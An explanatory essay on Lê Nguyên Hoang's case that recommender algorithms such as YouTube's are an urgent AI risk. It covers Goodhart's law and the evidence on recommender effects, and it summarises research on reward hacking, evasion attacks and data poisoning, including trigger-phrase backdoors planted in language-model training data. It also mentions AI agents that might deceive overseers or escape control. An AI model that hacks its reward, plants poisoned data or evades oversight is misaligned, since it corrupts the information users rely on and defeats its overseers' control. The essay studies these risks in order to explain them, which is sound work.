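# Lê Nguyên Hoang's case that recommender systems are the urgent AI risk

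## Who makes the case and what it claims

Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician who runs the French-language YouTube channel Science4All, argues that AI safety is urgent because of algorithms that billions of people already use, above all YouTube's video recommender. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of its best-known arguments concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Hoang takes AGI seriously too, but the argument does not depend on it. In *The fabulous endeavor*, the abstract of a talk, Hoang (2020) counts YouTube's algorithm among "today's most powerful AIs" and describes making such systems "robustly beneficial" as both urgent and a huge technical challenge.

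Hoang developed the case with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi, and in 2019 they published it as a book, *Le fabuleux chantier* ("the fabulous endeavour").

### What a recommender system does

A recommender system is an algorithm that narrows a large number of options, such as videos or posts, to the few that each user sees. *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay that makes a related case, gives YouTube, the Facebook news feed, Netflix, Twitter and Instagram as central examples. YouTube says its recommendations appear mainly on the homepage and in the "Up Next" panel shown while a video plays. When the company began building the system in 2008, it ranked videos by popularity and put them on a single "Trending" page. Someone who mostly watched cooking videos got sports and music, because those had the most views.

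Modern recommender systems personalise what each user sees. The system starts with a pool of candidate videos and a record of what the user has watched, clicked and skipped. It predicts how the user will respond to each candidate, sorts the candidates by that prediction, and shows the top of the list. The order depends on which response the engineers trained the system to predict. On the large platforms, that response is mostly engagement, which means the behaviour platforms measure and maximise, such as clicks, watch time and shares. Whatever the user does next becomes new training data.

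Hoang and El Mhamdi describe such systems in terms of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its actions to collect more of it. The algorithm learns to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a recommender, an action is a choice of videos and the reward might be minutes watched. The reward reflects whether a video is true or good for the viewer only if somebody has built that in.

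Alignment means making an algorithm pursue what people want it to pursue. For a recommender, that mostly means choosing r well. But Hoang and El Mhamdi stress that "what people want" is ambiguous. Someone who clicks on a fifth celebrity quarrel at one in the morning wants to see it, in one sense, but may also wish not to want it. Hoang and El Mhamdi use the word "volition" for what a person would prefer to prefer, as opposed to what they choose on impulse. They want algorithms to serve people's volitions, and clicks are a poor guide to those.

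A "robustly beneficial" algorithm stays beneficial despite errors, bad data, attacks and moral disagreement, which requires more than a well-intended reward. A recommender that normally promotes sound medical advice is beneficial, but not robustly so if a few thousand fake accounts can push a quack cure to the top of everyone's list. In a summary they posted before their book was published, El Mhamdi and Hoang call alignment "nearly a necessary and sufficient condition" for making powerful AIs robustly beneficial. Alignment is sufficient only if it is defined broadly, since five further chapters deal with what can still go wrong: unreliable data, voters who disagree, people who misjudge their own interests, algorithms that tamper with their own rewards, and computations spread over many machines.

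### The authors and their audience

The emphasis on attacks and failures fits both men's backgrounds. When the book appeared, El Mhamdi had just finished a doctorate in a distributed computing laboratory at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. That field studies how a network of machines can keep working when some break down or send false information. Hoang took a doctorate at Polytechnique Montréal and then worked at MIT before joining EPFL. According to SICT Doctoral School's *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, his job at EPFL combined research on the security of AI algorithms with explaining computer science to the public.

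Science4All is the larger part of that public work. Polytechnique Insights' *Lê Nguyên Hoang* reports that the channel has more than 220,000 subscribers, and the podcast Le Futurologue later put the figure at 240,000, with 19 million views in all. Hoang expected the channel's viewers to be the book's first readers. Waag's *Science4All*, an entry in a guide to learning about algorithms, judges the channel's videos on platform algorithms to be more technical than most French-language material about AI. It summarises their central idea as the claim that recommendation is an optimisation problem, and that somebody chose to optimise for engagement when they could have chosen truth or well-being.

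Hoang's argument draws on a video he took part in. On 14 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through France, 39 French science YouTubers released "Coronavirus: Chaque JOUR compte" ("each day counts"), which urged viewers to keep their distance and stay at home. At least 28 channels carried it, and it drew half a million views. Later that year Hoang (2020), in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, estimated that it might have saved around ten lives, and that ten million views might have saved hundreds. The estimate rests on guesses about how many viewers changed their behaviour and how fast the virus was spreading, and Hoang warns that small changes in these guesses alter the result a great deal. The argument depends only on the rough size of the effect. Volunteers had made a useful video for free, but it lacked distribution, which YouTube's recommender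 could have provided.

A discussion group at EPFL called Robustly Beneficial also formed around the book. Its wiki, written mostly by Hoang, El Mhamdi and their colleague Louis Faucon, collects references and open questions, with separate pages of suggestions for mathematicians, philosophers, doctors, journalists and ten other groups. The three also discussed a paper a week on the Robustly Beneficial podcast. They covered clinical trials, autonomous weapons and contact tracing, but kept returning to social media. Episode 20 is about the online contest between supporters and opponents of vaccination, and episode 23 is about the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*.

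### The book

Hoang and El Mhamdi (2019) wrote *Le fabuleux chantier*, a 296-page book from the French publisher EDP Sciences, for readers with no background in AI. It argues that making AIs beneficial is urgent, that doing so is a huge challenge, and that people with all sorts of talents should therefore have the best conditions to help.

The authors make the case for urgency in the first chapters. They begin with how widespread and influential algorithms already are, then turn to the side effects of recommender systems, including polarisation, addiction and junk news. After a chapter on the place of information in the history of civilisation, they finally discuss human-level AI, to which they assign a probability of at least 1% by 2025. They intended the figure as a very conservative floor, and they explicitly tell sceptics that the first thesis stands without it. A Swiss broadcast, Avis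 d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), departed from this order of importance by introducing the book with the worry that AI would soon become a "superintelligence".

In the fifth chapter of their book, the authors argue that financial and political incentives will keep AI progress from slowing much, and that trying to slow it would be a mistake, given what AI could do for healthcare, energy, research and activism. They want effort to go instead into making influential algorithms beneficial. A reader of the summary objected that it listed AI's harms but none of the benefits it had already brought. Hoang replied that the fifth chapter covers opportunities, but he conceded that the book has little on improvements to date.

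Much of the book's advice is for companies. Hoang and El Mhamdi urge Google and Facebook to organise and coordinate research on AI ethics, and to share their ethical dilemmas and perhaps parts of their code. Another reader doubted the value of this, arguing that AI safety needed academic researchers more than it needed to become a hot topic in corporations. Hoang answered that discussion inside the big technology companies was already growing and deserved encouragement, and that targeted conversations with academics might not reach enough people. The disagreement depends on who can change a recommender. If a company already runs the dangerous algorithm, outside research has no effect until the company adopts it.

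The most distinctive proposal is to restate ethical questions in computational terms. El Mhamdi complained, in EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*, that computer scientists leave such questions to ethicists, while ethicists hand them back as technical. The algorithms keep running in the meantime. In the wiki's example, somebody searches for "is climate change a hoax?" and the search engine must immediately return a list of results in some order. Whoever wrote the ranking has taken a position, deliberately or not, on what that person ought to see first. Hoang and El Mhamdi call this predicament "philosophy with a deadline", a phrase borrowed from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Their response is a "computational moral philosophy" that draws on data about people's moral judgements. It also uses complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem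 requires, to set limits on what a moral rule can demand, since a recommender cannot use a principle that no computer could apply in time. A second notice, EPFL (2020), describes Hoang and El Mhamdi as placing these questions in the domain of computer scientists. That is probably too strong, since the book closes with an appeal to social scientists, psychologists, economists and jurists as well.

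El Mhamdi told EPFL that people worry about an AI nobody can switch off, yet millions already cannot turn off their smartphones, because apps learn how to keep them attached. This comparison joins two different problems. In the familiar worry, a system's operators lose the power to stop it. A person who cannot put down a phone has trouble with self-control, and the company behind the app could still shut it down. The book's chapter on control has a stronger version of this argument. To interrupt YouTube's recommender, someone would probably have to convince a large part of the company's board, and there is no reason to expect that to be easy. Hoang and El Mhamdi add that a simple switch could itself be a weakness, because a drunk or blackmailed engineer, or a hacker, might use it.

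The book's title drew more objections than its contents. When Hoang and El Mhamdi posted their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, they said they planned to call the book "AI kills", with the fabulous endeavour in the subtitle. They admitted that the title was clickbait but defended it as accurate, because one chapter argues that recommenders had already contributed to deaths as a side effect of maximising attention. Commenters replied that a sensational title would politicise the subject and put off the readers most able to discuss it soberly. Hoang and El Mhamdi gave way and kept only the subtitle.

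EPFL announced an English edition for 2020, and the wiki listed it as pending, but it does not seem to have appeared. A later English-language biography of Hoang lists an earlier book under its English title, *The Equation of Knowledge*, but this one only under its French title.

### The numbers

Hoang bases the claim about scale on three figures. People watch 1 billion hours of YouTube a day, the site has 2 billion users, and 70% of views result from recommendations. Hoang takes the first two from YouTube's own publicity, and together they work out to half an hour per user per day. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, gave the third at the CES trade show in January 2018. Hoang often adds that YouTube gets 6.8 billion views a day, compared with 5.9 billion Google searches.

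The safer figure to use for the recommender's share of views is "more than half". It comes from a statement by one of the system's builders, published by Google in September 2021, which put recommendations ahead of channel subscriptions and search. This newer, vaguer figure is compatible with 70% but does not confirm it. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Hoang counts answering search queries among the algorithm's jobs, while Google's statement treats search as a separate source of views.

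Hoang reasons that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their reach would grow by about 70%. Of every 100 views, 70 come from recommendations. Doubling those gives 140, and the other 30 bring the total to 170. The argument changes little if the share is 50%, since the total would then be 150, still a very large effect for one change to one algorithm. Both calculations assume that science videos depend on recommendations as much as other videos do, and that viewers would keep accepting them at the same rate. A share of views is also not the same as a share of influence, because some people would have found the same video by searching for it.

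### From 2018 to 2026

Hoang set out a first plan in 2018, in *A Roadmap for Robust End-to-End Alignment*. The book came out in 2019, with a launch at EPFL on 28 November. Hoang returned to the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2020 to make the case in a post titled *Short-Term AI Alignment as a Priority Cause*, and defended it in the comments under the username len.hoang.lnh. The article on science communication followed in December. Hoang, Faucon and El Mhamdi published *Recommendation algorithms, a neglected opportunity for public health* in 2021.

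*Tournesol*, by Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, appeared in July 2021 and describes the platform of the same name, where volunteers judge which videos deserve recommending. *Solidago* (2022) describes the software that turns these judgements into scores. In 2024 Hoang published a second book on the subject, *La dictature des algorithmes*, with Jean-Lou Fourquet, and a paper on Goodhart's law with El Mhamdi. Hoang and El Mhamdi also wrote *On monotonicity in AI alignment* (2025) with others. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), a paper on combining comparisons with ratings, cites both the 2025 paper and the work on Tournesol.

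## How a recommender can do large-scale harm

In Hoang's threat model, a recommender can do harm without seeking power or escaping its makers. It can do so while performing an ordinary commercial task, because it performs that task billions of times a day and small faults add up. To show where these faults can arise, Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, divides the path from data to action into five jobs and gives each a person's name.

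### Five jobs, from data to action

Erin, Dave, Charlie, Bob and Alice are names for functions, and a single program may perform several of them. Erin collects data about the world, and Dave infers from the data what the world is probably like. Charlie scores how desirable that state of the world is. Bob turns Charlie's scores into rewards, and Alice acts to get as much reward as possible. Hoang separates the functions mainly to make the explanation clearer, and he covers all five because a system is often only as robust as its weakest component.

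On a video platform, Erin records uploads, clicks, watch times and likes. Some of these come from fake or hacked accounts, and the records leave out much that matters. A log can show that someone watched a vaccine video to the end, but not whether they then skipped their vaccination appointment. Hoang suggests using cryptographic signatures to establish where data come from, and concedes that collecting better data can conflict with privacy.

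Dave has to work out what the records mean. Forty minutes of watching may come from a fascinated viewer or from one who fell asleep with autoplay on. Hoang recommends Bayes' rule, P(T|D) = P(D|T) P(T) / P(D), which gives the probability of a theory T given data D. One theory might be that a marketing firm bought half the views. Hoang wants Dave to pass on several theories with their probabilities, because a system that relies on one theory has no protection if that theory is wrong.

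Engagement usually enters the system through Charlie's job, which is to score desirability. To do this properly, a platform would have to separate people's volitions from their impulses and deal with their disagreements. A platform that maximises watch time does neither, and treats the fact that people watched a video as proof that it was worth watching.

Hoang thinks it would be a mistake for Bob to pass Charlie's score straight to Alice, because an algorithm can sometimes raise its reward by corrupting the computation behind it, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a recommender rewarded according to satisfaction surveys might learn to steer people towards videos that put them in a generous mood just before the survey. Hoang proposes that Bob should also reward reliable data and penalise uncertainty, but nobody yet knows how to design such incentives well.

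Alice is the only component that acts, which is why Hoang calls it "the real danger". Its actions are just messages sent over the internet, but a recommender that suggested billions of anti-vaccine videos could cause a fall in vaccination. One that maximised watch time could do well by showing people whatever confirms their views. If Alice makes several billion choices a day and is right 99.9999% of the time, it still makes several thousand mistakes a day. Someone who discovers which videos the algorithm misjudges can add to these mistakes by uploading more such videos, which is known as an evasion attack.

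When engagement is the reward, Dave, Charlie and Bob do almost nothing, and clicks pass more or less directly from Erin to Alice. The company wants revenue, viewers click on what catches their eye, and creators copy whatever the algorithm last promoted. The algorithm then learns from the viewers and creators it has just influenced, and nobody has to intend the result. The software doesn't resist a change of reward, which makes this threat easier to correct than a power-seeking AI would be, but the people who profit from the present reward do resist. El Mhamdi and Hoang say that while one of them worked at Google, reviewers there held up their paper on Goodhart's law because it named YouTube, though some would have accepted the same passage about other platforms.

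### When the measure stops tracking the goal

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's most detailed study of what happens when Charlie's scores are slightly wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out when this happens and how much damage it does.

Their model is M = G + ξ. For a recommender, G is the goal, a video's true value. M is the measure that the platform can compute, such as predicted watch time, and ξ is the difference between them. Most of the paper assumes that G and ξ are independent, so knowing a video's true value doesn't help predict the error in the measure. Let ε² be the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G. The correlation between measure and goal over all videos is then ρ = 1/√(1+ε²). If ε is 0.1, ρ is about 0.995, which most engineers would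 consider very good.

But a recommender shows only the few videos with the highest M, so the relevant quantity is the value of G among the top fraction α of videos, as α gets smaller. That value depends on how often M is extremely wrong.

Suppose first that the goal and the errors both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Extreme errors are then so rare that a very high M still indicates a very good video. The correlation within the top fraction falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, and stricter selection keeps improving the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang put the rough limit of safe selection at α = exp(−1/(2ε²)). If ρ is 0.99, that is about one video in 50 billion.

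The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. The paper's main example is a power law, in which the probability density of an error of size x falls off as x^(−β). If β = 3.5, the average error above any minimum is 1.67 times that minimum. Suppose every video's true worth lies between 0 and 1, and only videos with M above 10 are shown. A worthless video then needs an error of at least 10 to be shown, while a perfect one needs at least 9. The worthless videos shown therefore have an average M of 16.7, and the perfect ones an average of 16. Among the videos shown, a higher score tends to mean a worse video.

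El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this negative correlation the strong Goodhart's law. In the weak version, the correlation is near zero, so further optimisation is useless but harmless. They find the weak version when the goal is bounded and the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a thinner tail than a power law. The goal then improves until it reaches a plateau. Their formula for the plateau's height is unreliable because they use 1 as the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, when the correct value is 1/12.

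Their rule of thumb for heavy tails is that selecting a fraction smaller than about ε = √(ρ⁻²−1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation. This limit is about 48% at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. To select the top 1% safely, a platform would need a correlation of 0.99995. A homepage that picks a few dozen videos out of many millions selects a far smaller fraction than any of these limits.

These percentages give an order of magnitude at best. The theorem behind them covers very small values of ε and one family of distributions, and the mistake about the variance also affects its constants. The paper's results are much less alarming when the goal itself follows a power law. If the goal has a thinner tail than the errors and ε is 1/256, optimisation begins to backfire only when the platform selects about one item in four million. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation among top items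 rises towards 1, and stronger optimisation gives better results. The risk therefore depends greatly on whether a platform's best videos are more extreme than its worst misjudgements.

Even when the correlation is negative, the selected videos may still be better than average as a group, because the correlation only describes their order within that group. In the power-law case with a bounded goal, the average quality of the selected videos first rises as selection gets harsher, then falls back to the average of all videos. At that point, the platform's selection is no better or worse than choosing at random.

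The goal collapses only if quality and error are linked. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have heavier tails for worse items. As selection gets harsher, the expected goal falls without limit. Something like this could happen on a video platform if most harmful videos drew few viewers while a few spread very widely, and useful videos drew steadier audiences. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not measure whether videos follow this pattern.

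Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and classify outcomes by what happens to the goal. They call the effect benign if the correlation vanishes while the goal keeps rising, as with normal distributions, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. In their example of a strong effect, low quality makes large errors more likely, and the expected goal shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1) as the threshold m rises. A larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by four when b is 3 and by sixteen when b is 5, so the lighter tail does more damage in this example. This complicates the earlier paper's message that heavy tails are the danger. An engineer would need to know how errors relate to quality as well as how large they get.

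### A viewer whose tastes move

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a recommender and its users could produce heavy-tailed errors. They illustrate this with a simulated user. Each item of content is a number, and the user's original taste is 0.2. The user's current preference is a weighted average of that taste and everything shown so far, so exposure shifts it. The user says whether the next item should be higher or lower, and the algorithm adjusts by an amount that depends on a setting called ω. Satisfaction over 100 rounds depends on how close each item comes to the user's current preference.

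The designers of this imaginary algorithm make only one mistake, underestimating how impressionable the user is. In their measure, they assume that the user's original taste carries as much weight as 50 items of content, when it really carries as much as five. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and found a correlation of 0.8 between measure and goal. The best available value scored 56,539 on the goal. The designers would have chosen the value that scored best on their measure, at 61,099, but it scored only 986 on the goal, less than 2% of what they could have achieved.

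The example shows how a test that looks reasonable can pick a terrible algorithm, but it has two odd features. First, the scoring formula gives up to 100,000 points for a single perfect match, more than the best algorithm earned in all 100 rounds, so a few very close matches can decide the ranking. That may account for some of the heavy tail. Second, the "goal" measures satisfaction by the user's shifted preferences, so it does not capture the usual complaint about addictive recommenders, that they change what people want.

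El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that the simulation is not compelling evidence about practice. Their theorems are not conclusive about real platforms either. Most of them assume independence, which probably fails once an algorithm changes its own users, and nobody can measure the tail of ξ directly without a way to observe G. The work does establish the narrower but useful point that a high correlation in tests on past data is not enough to show that maximising the measure is safe.

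### Hostile data

The errors described so far were accidents, but on a real platform people make money or win influence by causing them. Writing as len.hoang.lnh, Hoang pointed out that creators respond to every small change in a recommender with new tactics, much as website owners do to rank higher in search results. Hoang calls such environments Byzantine, meaning that some participants may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Most of these creators are just adapting, but others use data poisoning, feeding an algorithm false or manipulative data so that it learns what the attacker wants it to learn. A network of fake accounts can do this to a recommender by watching, liking and sharing content.

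A Byzantine-resilient method tolerates a minority of malicious participants. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that no method can tolerate half or more without outside information. Suppose half the users report −1 and the other half +1. The algorithm should give an answer close to −1 if the first half are honest, and close to +1 if the second half are. The data are identical in both cases, so the algorithm must give the same answer, which cannot be close to both.

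Even a small minority of fake accounts does some damage if honest people disagree. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) prove this with a similar argument in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*. Suppose 100 accounts rate a video, 90 giving it −1 and ten giving it +1, and ten of the 100 are fake. If the fakes are the ten who gave +1, the honest average is −1. But those ten may be a sincere minority and the fakes may be among the other 90, in which case the honest average is about −0.78. No algorithm can tell from the ratings alone which case is true, so its estimate of the honest average will be off by at least 0.11 in at least one of them. The error grows with the share of fake accounts and with how much honest opinions can differ.

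Disagreement among honest users therefore makes attackers harder to detect. If all honest users supplied plenty of data of the same kind, an honest majority would be enough to secure the result. But recommenders have to learn from people with different tastes, and defences can then fail even when most users are honest. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) reports an experiment on recognising handwritten digits in which each of ten honest participants held examples of only one digit. Training broke down before malicious participants made up a quarter of the total, although existing theory put the breaking point at one half.

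Honest users may not be the majority, because an algorithm counts accounts and one person can open thousands. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite the 6 billion fake accounts that Facebook removed in 2019. That figure leaves out the fake accounts Facebook missed, but it shows how easy they are to make. The researchers expect generative AI to make it even easier, and they want much better ways to certify that an account belongs to a real person.

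### From recommenders to language models

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* applies the same reasoning to language models. These models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it unverified, written by people who disagree. According to the paper, they also reach their best accuracy by memorising that text, including rare passages. This is bad for privacy, since a strictly private method must produce nearly the same model with or without any one person's data. It also helps poisoners, whose text the model may memorise along with everyone else's. The paper concludes that developers cannot have both the highest accuracy and strong security guarantees. It regards fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, as a patch that guarantees little. It calls for a moratorium on deploying and selling large AI models at scale, and on any similar model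 trained mostly on varied user-generated data, which would include many recommenders.

The theorems are about worst-case guarantees. In the paper's example, one user in a thousand is malicious, a model has a trillion parameters, and the squared error cannot be guaranteed to stay below about a million. The vectors in the example can have a squared length of a trillion, so an error of that size is about a thousandth of their length. Experiments are needed to find out whether an attacker could do much with it.

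In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published the best-known poisoning experiment, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

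This supports the paper's warning, though not through its theorem about poisoning. In the theorem, the unavoidable error shrinks as the attackers' share of the data shrinks, so a share this small should hardly matter. The trigger probably works because it creates a situation that no honest text covers, so no honest examples counteract the poison. The attack was narrow, however. Further training on clean text weakened a related attack, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether such triggers survive developers' safety training before release.

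Propaganda is closer to what Hoang and El Mhamdi fear. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would end up in training data. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they scanned. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance of success per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The team simulated the planting and did not post on real sites.

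They then trained small models on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Ordinary fine-tuning, the patch that El-Mhamdi and colleagues distrust, cut the gap from 19 percentage points to under three, though these models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

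Poison can also degrade a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the poisoned share p of their training data grew. The loss of quality roughly followed C·p^a, and both C and a rose with model size. A larger C makes a given share of poison more harmful, while a larger a makes the harm fade faster as the share shrinks. Traces of poison would therefore barely affect a test of overall quality, even though 250 documents can plant a trigger.

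None of these experiments involved a recommender, and the fine-tuning result may not carry over to one. Developers end a language model's training with examples they have chosen. A recommender that keeps learning from clicks has no such final stage unless its owner adds one, and each new batch of data comes from the same public, including fake accounts.

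## Whether this is the most urgent AI risk

In a February 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hoang argued that the forum's readers should treat short-term alignment, his name for aligning algorithms already in use, as "today's greatest priority cause", whether or not they worried about AGI. This is a stronger claim than saying that recommenders can do large-scale harm, which could be true even if other AI risks deserve attention first.

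### The 2020 argument

Hoang argues that information shapes what people believe, want and do. Doctors, donors and voters act on what they have read or watched, and repeated exposure changes their habits. Recommenders control much of what people see, including perhaps 70% of views on YouTube. Hoang concludes that aligning them would help with nearly every other problem, since progress on each depends on what people know about it.

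His most concrete example is measles, which killed 140,000 people in 2018, according to the World Health Organization. Hoang reasons that if better information could have prevented even 10% of those deaths, aligned recommenders could save tens of thousands of lives from measles alone. But 10% of those deaths is 14,000, not tens of thousands, and he gives no evidence for the 10%. Most measles deaths happen in poor countries where many children cannot get the vaccine, and better video recommendations would not give them access to it.

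Hoang also expects an aligned recommender to steer donors towards effective charities and to show viewers what happens on factory farms. This assumes that the recommender would share effective altruists' priorities. If it served its users' volitions instead, its priorities might differ, because many people would still prefer a cookery video to factory-farm footage after careful reflection.

The last step of Hoang's argument concerns AGI, which he says is why he cares so much about the subject. A better recommender could draw attention to long-term risks. A problem that already exists is also easier to explain to engineers and politicians, so it could bring recruits to alignment research and give them practice. That practice should carry over to AGI alignment where the two problems overlap, such as in combining conflicting preferences or persuading a company to change its product. It would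 help less with a system that might deceive its overseers, something nobody has shown a recommender doing.

One commenter replied that Hoang had shown that the work was plausible, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Forum readers usually compare causes by their scale, how solvable they are and how few people already work on them, and Hoang's post did not do this. The commenter added that health problems in poor countries already have well-known solutions that do not depend on recommenders. Hoang answered that the impact of recommenders is very hard to quantify, and that many donors have never heard of those solutions. He pointed out that *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* had attempted a numerical comparison, with low confidence, and he took the uncertainty as a sign of neglect. He may well be right, but a neglected problem can still be less important than other problems,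 such as malaria.

Hoang's main evidence in this exchange was an experiment at Facebook. He said that in 2013 the company removed 10% of negative posts from some users' feeds and 10% of positive posts from others'. Within a week, the first group was posting more positive content and the second more negative. He called the intervention minimal and suggested that an aligned recommender could do far more.

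The original paper describes a stronger intervention and a very small effect. The experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), ran for a week in January 2012 and involved 689,003 users. Whenever a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind, positive or negative, had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations. Hoang had the direction right, but the experiment gives little reason to expect large effects on individuals. It does support his point about scale, because Kramer and colleagues calculated that even smaller effects would change hundreds of thousands of emotional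 expressions a day across Facebook. They measured only the words people posted, not people's beliefs or habits.

### Mute news

Hoang thinks mute news may be a bigger problem than false information, which is the focus of much of the debate about social media. Mute news is important information that few people see because other content crowds it out. Deleting falsehoods doesn't get useful videos watched. In *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, he notes that YouTube removed 200,000 videos after consulting health authorities about medical misinformation. He proposes that platforms also identify the best content and promote it on a huge scale.

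Mute news is harder to measure than fake news. A fact-checker can compare a false claim with the evidence, but anyone who says that a subject gets too little attention has to judge how much it deserves. Hoang accepts that people will probably never fully agree on what is important, and suggests voting.

Hoang uses the French COVID video to estimate the harm in lives. To calculate that it saved ten lives, he assumes that half the population was already being careful, and that careful people infected 0.8 others on average while careless people infected two. He also assumes that 80% of the video's viewers were already careful and that it persuaded half of the rest. If each of the half a million views came from a different person, 50,000 people changed their behaviour. By the same reasoning, ten million views would have persuaded a million people and saved about 200 lives, which is the source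 of his "hundreds".

The model could underestimate the effect of reaching a wider audience. It assumes that half the general public was careless, compared with a fifth of the science channels' viewers, so each extra view might have persuaded more people. But it also projects exponential growth over eight weeks, and France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, three days after the video appeared, after which the law required most of what the video had recommended. The estimate is therefore probably too high, though an equally good video about a danger that governments were ignoring could matter more.

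### Recommenders and AI agents

In later forum comments, Hoang gave three more reasons to take recommenders seriously. One starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system might pursue a trivial goal. Hoang argued that people who accept this should worry about the most sophisticated maximisers, whatever they maximise. He believed these were recommenders, because companies had put far more money and computing power into them than into GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

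That premise was plausible in 2020 but no longer holds. By late 2026, AI agents built on language models write and run programs, operate other software and complete long technical projects with little supervision, whereas a recommender chooses items from a catalogue. Hoang is right that an algorithm with a simple task need not be simple, but the orthogonality thesis does not imply that maximising watch time will produce general intelligence.

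Hoang's threat model depends little on the premise, since in that model a recommender does harm through its reach and doesn't need to be very intelligent. His claim that recommenders should take priority over other AI risks depends on it more. If a highly capable agent escaped human control, people might never get a chance to correct the mistake, whereas a company can change its ranking algorithm whenever it chooses, even if the harm already done is hard to repair. Recommenders have the stronger claim to urgency in another sense, because they already influence billions of people.

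Hoang also quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who warned that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. YouTube receives 500 hours of new video a minute, so nobody can inspect more than a small fraction of what its algorithm learns from. This is a good reason not to dismiss recommenders as simple, but not knowing how a system works isn't evidence that it is dangerous. Yudkowsky's warning also applies to language models.

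Hoang's remaining argument is that recommenders are a risk factor, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as something that makes other catastrophes more likely. Hoang imagines a pandemic much worse than COVID-19 during which everybody is following political scandals. Recommenders would not have caused the pandemic, but they would have weakened the response. This is the most durable of his three arguments, because it still applies if AI agents turn out to be the greater direct danger. It holds only if recommenders distract people more than newspapers, television and ordinary curiosity would on their own.

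### The evidence on users

Researchers have mostly tested whether recommenders radicalise people or divide them politically. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covered 23 studies. Fourteen implicated YouTube's recommender in leading users to problematic content, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. Yesilada and Lewandowsky warned that researchers had little access to the system, so their models of it might be wrong. In many studies, researchers also struggled to separate what the algorithm promoted from what viewers wanted.

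Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) addressed that problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They had several automated accounts replay the same real person's viewing history. One account then kept copying that person's choices, while the others followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw less partisan content than the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When an account with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos. These results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube now pulls typical viewers towards extremes, but weaker evidence about the years before YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, when Hoang and El Mhamdi were writing their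 book.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested whether recommendations changed the political opinions of nearly 9,000 people. They built a site that looked like YouTube and altered YouTube's real recommendations to make them balanced or politically slanted. Even heavy slanting had little effect on participants' policy views. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this study when it cautions that the causal link between recommendation and polarisation is hard to establish. But the study tested only brief exposure, while Hoang's argument concerns years of daily use.

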